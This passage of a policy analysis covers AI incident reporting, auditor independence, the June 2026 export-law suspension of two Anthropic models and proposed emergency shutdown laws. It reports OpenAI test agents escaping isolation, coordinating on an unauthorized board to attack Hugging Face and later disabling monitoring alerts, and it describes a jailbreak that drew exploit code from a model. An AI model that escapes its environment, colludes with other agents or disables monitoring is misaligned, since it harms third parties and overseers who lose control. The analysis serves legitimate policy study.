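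OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

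Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The attack fits two of the four parts of the American definition of a reportable incident poorly. Nothing in California's account suggests that the agents took a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had "materialized" in the ordinary sense of that word.

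The attack was plainly a loss of control, so the FRONTIER Act would have required a report. SB 53 probably did not require one, because the attack caused no bodily injury. If Gluck's broader version is right, the answer depends on whether Hugging Face lost property. The company presumably spent money investigating and repairing its systems, but a court might not treat that as a loss of property.

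The best argument for a duty to report under SB 53 is that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. The test was meant to measure hacking inside the environment, not escapes from it, so the exception for tests should not apply. But California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely exploited a flaw it had overlooked. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This later discovery fits the deception part of the definition better, and it could be reportable under SB 53 even if nobody was harmed.

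In Europe, the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches covers attacks of this kind. OpenAI could argue that an unreleased model was not yet on the European market, but that argument would not work for a model already on sale there.

Shorter deadlines would have made no difference in this case, because OpenAI made its announcement before even a 48-hour deadline would have expired. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have fallen on 22 July, a 72-hour deadline on 23 July, the European five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

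The more important delay came earlier, in the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's conclusion about its agents. California also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

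Where these texts specify when the reporting period starts, they tie it to what the developer knows, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps if a company has the evidence and draws no conclusion from it, but not if it never collected the evidence. A legislature could start the period when a careful developer would have discovered the incident, and require developers to log what their agents do so that an investigator can work out when that was.

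The FRONTIER Act's broad trigger is unclear because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". It might or might not cover an agent that briefly leaves its test environment to open a public web page. One developer could report only dramatic cases while another, afraid of fines, reported every trivial one, so their totals would show little about which was safer. A narrower definition might cover any agent that acts without permission on a computer system outside the developer's test environment. It would include the attack on Hugging Face and the disabled monitoring, but exclude an agent that only gives a wrong answer.

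### The investigation and California's lawsuit

In August, a coalition of officials from 15 states responded by using their general powers to demand more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", but the other accounts describe a test. The difference matters legally because the duty to publish a report on a model applies only once the model is deployed.

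California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

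The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties and surrender profits. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with the state. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more controls on agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

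The older laws don't require 50 deaths, a listed weapon or a critical safety incident, and the FRONTIER Act's savings clause for generally applicable laws would probably leave them in place. But they work slowly and after the event, and a judge will have to decide what counts as careless testing without a statute that defines it. If SB 53 had made every loss of control reportable, the state might have learned of some of the 80 cases before July.

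SB 53 could still become part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unfair business practice, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking those policies would also breach SB 53, but only if they were part of OpenAI's published framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their published commitments short.

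Employees can tell the government what a company does not report. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up. Newsom's panel would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, who may know as much and risk less by speaking up.

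### Independent verification

An outside verifier with the right to interview OpenAI's researchers could have found the weakness before July, without waiting for an incident, because the researchers had already said which monitoring they thought the company needed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a "very large" developer would choose an independent verification organization from those the Commerce Department had licensed, and would presumably pay it. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

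The verifier would report at least every six months. The department and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

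The bill would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce "as soon as practicable", and within 72 hours at most, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a verifier could have met that deadline after the attack had ended. A limit of a few hours would be more useful for an attack by software.

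The verifier's dependence on its client is harder to fix. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they keep getting work, CalMatters reports. Few developers would count as "very large," so a verifier would have only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could ruin it.

The bill addresses this partly through licensing. The department would revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. That gives verifiers a reason to record their doubts. But the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since no small firm could insure itself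 against a catastrophe. With that protection, losing its license would be the main penalty for a careless verifier, and the department might hesitate to revoke a license if few firms held one.

California's SB 813 takes a more gradual approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version of the bill that would create a seven-member commission by 1 July 2027. The commission would write minimum standards for checking that an AI system complies with state law, and advanced standards for judging whether it goes well beyond what the law requires. An auditor able to apply the advanced standards could qualify as an independent verification organization. The state could suspend or remove an auditor for conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

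The committee's summary of SB 813 includes no duty for developers to hire a verifier, no guaranteed access for verifiers to models or staff, and no procedure for imminent danger. It also says that failing to meet a standard would not in itself make a company liable. The bill would therefore regulate the quality of verifiers without giving them much power. According to CalMatters, California now has laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them, and Newsom has brought forward their implementation.

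His panel would go further, requiring independent tests and licensing the people who carry them out. It also suggests that state officials, rather than the companies, could assign the auditors. An auditor would then lose no business by giving a developer a bad report. But the state would need enough expertise to choose well, and auditors might depend on the officials instead. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, with a fee set in advance, would reduce both problems.

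### Near misses in aviation and in deliberate misuse

In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for AI rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation is the best-known example of learning from near misses. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to pilots at other airlines.

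NASA has run a national aviation safety reporting system for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in about 100,000 reports a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA removes names from the reports and warns the people who can fix a hazard. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, so pilots have a good reason to admit mistakes.

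Reports don't prevent accidents unless somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other at that airport, 85 of them very close. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that the board had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to show pilots the traffic around them, but the FAA had not required it. An AI incident law could fail in the same way if it required an agency to collect reports without requiring it to act on them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review every developer's report and to send Congress and the President anonymized totals once a year,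 but a review need not lead to any action.

The comparison with aviation is fairly good for failures such as an agent's escape. Developers use similar testing methods, so a warning from one could help the others, and engineers can often reproduce the fault. A confidential system might persuade developers to share more, since a company that expects each admission to appear in a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer more. OpenAI disclosed fewer losses of control publicly than it admitted to California.

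Deliberate misuse differs from pilot error because a person who is trying to make a weapon hides what he is doing, while a pilot who reports a mistake wants to avoid repeating it. Attackers also learn from what the industry publishes, so a detailed account of how somebody nearly got past a model's safeguards could help the next person succeed. An attacker who finds one method blocked looks for another, whereas a hazard fixed in aviation usually stays fixed. NASA's system was not built for such people, and its protections exclude crimes.

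Suppose the developer in the office chatbot case notices the employee's questions after three weeks, closes his account and calls the police, who arrest him before anyone is hurt. This is the most valuable kind of near miss for a law on misuse, because it shows how a real person got past the safeguards. Yet it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. Nobody stole the weights, no harm occurred, and the model answered the user without escaping control or deceiving its developer. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes the case too, because it requires actual harm.

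The FRONTIER Act's July text has no separate category for near misses, and the full wording of Trahan's November rewrite was still unpublished at the end of that month. A suitable clause would require a developer to report confidentially to the agency when it finds that its model has substantially helped a user towards one of the listed weapons or attacks, even if no harm followed. The agency could then warn other developers about the method without making it public.

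The duty to report a user would have to apply only after human review. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 100 of whom want to build a weapon, and an automatic filter flags 90 of those 100 and one in every 1,000 of the others. The filter would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. If trained reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the flagged innocent users and none of the dangerous ones, about 190 cases would remain, few enough for an agency to examine properly. Roughly half of those would still concern innocent people, such as students and vaccine researchers, so the clause would also need to limit who could see the reports and how long the government could keep them.

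## The June 2026 suspension of two AI models under export law

In June 2026 American officials learned of a weakness in a newly released model and wanted it off the market, but no federal AI statute let them order that. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The Commerce Department used export law instead, and within hours two of the world's most capable models were offline everywhere.

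### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation and blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, for defensive security work.

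At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and applied "until further notice".

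Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the department on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal grounds and evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

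On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the version with stronger safeguards stayed offline longer. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, because they could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

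### The license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules. An export can be a shipment abroad or, according to BIS's *Export*, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

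Suppose three people in the United States were using Fable 5: a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, an Indian citizen with permanent residence, and an American who planned to attack a hospital's network. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from serving the engineer but not the other two.

The department usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. In urgent cases it can instead send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly, without publishing them, to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers, whereas the June 2026 letter covered every foreign national in the world.

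Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is BIS's regulation *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which allows these letters when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The other is a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

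The regulation fits a worldwide ban poorly, since the ban also covers people with no connection to Chinese military intelligence, such as a nurse in Norway. Officials must also presume under the regulation that they will refuse a license, so Anthropic could expect little from applying for one. The section on emerging technologies is broader, but under it officials normally consult other agencies and the public before controlling a technology. The House members asked whether the department had done this and, if not, what entitled it to skip this step.

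### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on a server. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions are still on the bureau's website.

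Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds another problem in the rule on deemed exports, which excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. A chatbot's user receives even less of the underlying technology.

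The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that a foreign laboratory can distill a model through ordinary access, which might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the argument would apply to almost any capable model that foreigners can use, and the department had never treated other such models this way.

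The second reply is that some of the models' answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory addresses the danger of misuse much more directly, but it covers only dangerous answers, which most people don't ask for. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

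Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The case is strongest for foreign employees who can access the model's weights, though barring them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model. It is weaker for ordinary users. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and members would have had little reason to do so if the department already had that power.

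### Review by a court

A company that objects to a federal agency's order can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can cancel the order if it is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. But U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export control decisions under the 2018 act, with narrow exceptions, from both this kind of review and the duty to consult the public. ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

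Courts can still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers in the statute. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers, even though the export law of the time made the decision final. But such claims are hard to win, because showing that the department's evidence was weak is not enough.

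Anthropic complied with the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. The department lifted the controls a week later, with the case still pending and no ruling on whether access to a model is an export. Courts are reluctant to decide the legality of an order that is no longer in force, so a short suspension may escape review even if it was unlawful.

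### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dates and the wording of the letter are well documented, but the reasons for it are not, because Lutnick gave none. The government's case comes mainly from an unnamed official, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose version Rozenshtein summarizes. Anthropic gave its side the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and in more detail on 30 June.

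| Disputed point | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak made possible | Something like a working cyberweapon, according to Sacks | Finding minor software flaws, with attack code for one of them |
| Whether other models could do the same | No public answer | Yes, including much weaker ones |
| Whether officials first asked for a fix or a pause | Yes, and Anthropic refused | The statement of 12 June mentions no such request |
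| Whether the problem is solved | Lutnick said his department had analyzed and approved Fable 5 | A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Both sides agree that someone found one, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon found it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic later confirmed Amazon's role, and says the company's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code.

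Anthropic's most important claim is that when it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all eight succeeded. If so, suspending Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, which lends the claim some support, though less than repeating the tests would.

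Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, so this finding is awkward for the department if Anthropic has reported it accurately.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and he welcomed the export order. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but if Sacks is right, it had already turned down a request. If the government had given written reasons, it would have been much easier to tell whether the order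 was a security measure or a reprisal.

### What export law supplied and what it lacked

Export law let officials act quickly, without a new rule or a judge's permission. Spencer Fane's lawyers say that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The law also let officials reach users in every country through one company, and it allowed secrecy, which was useful because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Some of this depended on the product, since Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on servers, but a letter could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

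Developers could not tell from the law what would trigger a suspension. Anthropic argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every new release if officials applied that standard to all developers. The department may have had a more demanding standard in mind, but outsiders could not have known it.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first. A legislature could use similar criteria, though it would want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

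The suspension also had no set end date. Anthropic worked on blocking the technique, but the official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing Fable 5.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter of 30 June in return for three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

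The order's worst flaw was that it used export law, which restricts access by nationality, to prevent misuse. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a hospital's security team in London. In practice, it cut off everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

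### The case for acting first

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defense of the order. If officials believe that a jailbreak may put dangerous abilities in foreign hands, the cautious course is to stop access at once and argue about the technical details later. A detailed statute might also fail in an emergency. Nobody had been hurt, so on 12 June officials would have struggled to show that a catastrophe as large as SB 53 defines was close, and the next emergency may be of a kind that no legislator anticipated.

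This argument has limits, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a suspension costs customers $10 million a day, and officials initially see a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that someone will use the jailbreak to cause $20 billion of damage. The suspension then prevents $20 million of expected harm a day and is worth its cost. If tests later show that attackers could do nine tenths of the damage with other models, the suspension prevents only $2 million of expected harm a day, and officials should end it. The early uncertainty justifies a quick order on thin evidence, but it also means someone must review the order as soon as the test results arrive. An official could act within the hour and still be required to give the company written reasons a few days later, in confidence if necessary.

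Several critics of the order accept that the government should be able to stop a model. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that officials must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules that protect the decision from "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic similarly accepts this power but wants a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's own AEGIS draft, which all became public after the suspension, would write such a power into law.

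Until Congress passes one, Just Security judges that the department may have little choice but to send more private letters. That could discourage the reports the department relies on. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, and its own researchers' discovery led to it losing that product for more than two weeks. Another company in that position may be more reluctant to tell the government what it has found.

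## Emergency powers to suspend a model

A statute that lets officials suspend a model must specify seven things: what must have happened before they can act (the trigger), how sure they must be (the standard of proof), who decides, what that person may order, how long the order lasts, who can review it, and when officials must lift it. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 specified little beyond who had decided and what Anthropic had to do. Several proposals would fill in the rest. They differ most on whether an official should act before or after a judge has seen the evidence.

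### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A risk can therefore be present today even if the attack is years away. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend any model that currently carries a material chance of killing more than 50 people. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a drafter who wants the power to apply only when the harm is close should say so in the bill.

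The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can skip it and explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. To suspend the model for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written statement of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts. A developer could therefore have a model suspended for 135 days with only one full finding.

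The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it, a term the bill does not define. The Secretary also picks the hearing officer and makes the final determination, and is therefore the first to rule on the Secretary's own order.

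No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, no judge would ever consider whether the evidence had justified it. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could escape review in this way. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A company's claim that an order punished it for its political views might not fit that exception, though American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether. The federal district court in Washington can cancel a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the review unless the court orders otherwise.

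The rest of the section is drafted more carefully. An order can apply to particular customers, uses or channels, or only while a certain safeguard is missing, so the Secretary could block requests for attack code without blocking homework help. The order must describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the order, and any repair that would help. The bill does not expressly require the narrowest order that would work, but it comes close. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. A company whose whole model is offline could therefore argue that a partial block would be enough.

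An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its output. So a developer couldn't comply by distilling the model into a smaller one and selling that.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not return to export law for that purpose, and a developer could sue if they tried. But they could still use export law on a different ground. Lutnick's letter partly cited the danger that technology would reach foreign military intelligence services, and a future Secretary could write the same letter and deny that catastrophic risk was a major reason for it.

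### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to suspend a model to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill also requires companies to maintain the technical means to carry out an order, so they would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. Most of the other proposals assume that a company can do this. A company can usually stop a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but thousands of agents working on other people's systems may be harder to stop. Officials would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether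 customers could switch to a backup or an older version of the model.

The bill announced in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The incidents are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Lieu's office describes the power more broadly, as applying to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm".

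Some of these can happen before anyone is hurt, so the trigger works reasonably well for a model that escapes its developer's control, but it works badly for misuse. In the office chatbot case, the model teaches the employee about pathogens without hiding anything or resisting any instruction. The Secretary could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but that stretches the idea of losing control. Otherwise the Secretary could not use the power until the tenth death. The Secretary could tell the company that an account looks risky, and the company would need to be able to suspend it, but nothing in the text clearly requires the company to suspend the account before an incident.

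Another difficulty is that the bill might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so its wording can't have been a response to the attack, although the sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill.

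An order under this bill has no expiry date, and the bill gives no criteria for lifting it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

### A judge first, or a judge afterwards

Under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge of the district court in Washington before anyone could halt a model, CNA reports. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic defends this requirement. He argues that halting a model is a substantial power and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compares the procedure to how American law handles urgent dangers in workplaces. The court could stop a company's internal use of a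 model as well as its public release, and even the draft's critics consider this an improvement on older proposals.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a California report, proposes letting state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with advice from outside experts. An order to halt a model would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it straight away. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened and update its guidance, a step the federal bills don't include.

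The developer would have the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that it would also apply when the company is unable to do so. Developers would have to plan the shutdown with their cloud providers, and independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers.

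The suspension power is a recommendation, and the legislature would have to pass it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents it alongside a separate power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot initiative would instead let a new commission issue emergency orders.

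Federal law might not displace a California power to shut down models. The FRONTIER Act's July text preempts state duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and an order to stop a model is none of these. Its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. The AEGIS draft appears to preempt more. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, reads one provision as barring states from suspending a model even to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. Cimino has since said that Anthropic would clarify the states' role in shutdown capacity.

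Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power was not designed for emergencies. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments instead.

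| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft | California report | EU, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Breach of duties, or concern about systemic risk |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then written finding | Determination that the incident occurred | Detailed case, no deference from the court | Compelling evidence | An evaluation, for risk reduction |
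| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge | State officials | European Commission |
| Measures | All or part of development, deployment or internal use | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Suspension, including internal use | Least restrictive that works | Reduce risk, restrict, withdraw, recall |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit | Unclear from press accounts | Until the danger passes | No limit |
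| Review | In the department, then in court after a final order | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Before the order | In court at once, with the order in force | EU courts, afterwards |
| Lifting | When stated criteria are met or the risk has gone | No criteria | Unclear from press accounts | When the danger has passed | No criteria |

Two other federal proposals were too unfinished in November to compare with these. Trahan had released only an outline of her rewrite, and Semafor reported that the text Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on was not public.

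### A cyberattack planned for midnight

At 6 am on a Saturday, a developer's security staff find that a criminal group is using the company's model to write malware for a regional power grid. The group's messages mention midnight. The company closes the accounts, but within an hour the group is back with stolen identities, and it seems to need the model to finish the work. The company promises a better filter by Monday and refuses to restrict other users until then. The times in the table are invented and are optimistic for both designs.

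| Time | Order first (FRONTIER Act) | Court first (AEGIS draft) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | Commerce receives the company's logs | Commerce receives the company's logs |
| 11 am | The Secretary decides that there is no time to give notice | Lawyers start to write the case, including why no alternative would work |
| Noon | Commerce orders a block on cyber requests from unverified customers | Engineers prepare sworn statements |
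| 1 pm | The company applies the block | The lawyers are still writing |
| 4 pm | The company starts work on its new filter | Commerce files its request |
| 6 pm | The company can apply to have the order lifted | A judge hears both sides by video |
| 9 pm | The block continues | The judge rules for Commerce |
| 10 pm | The block continues | The company applies the block |

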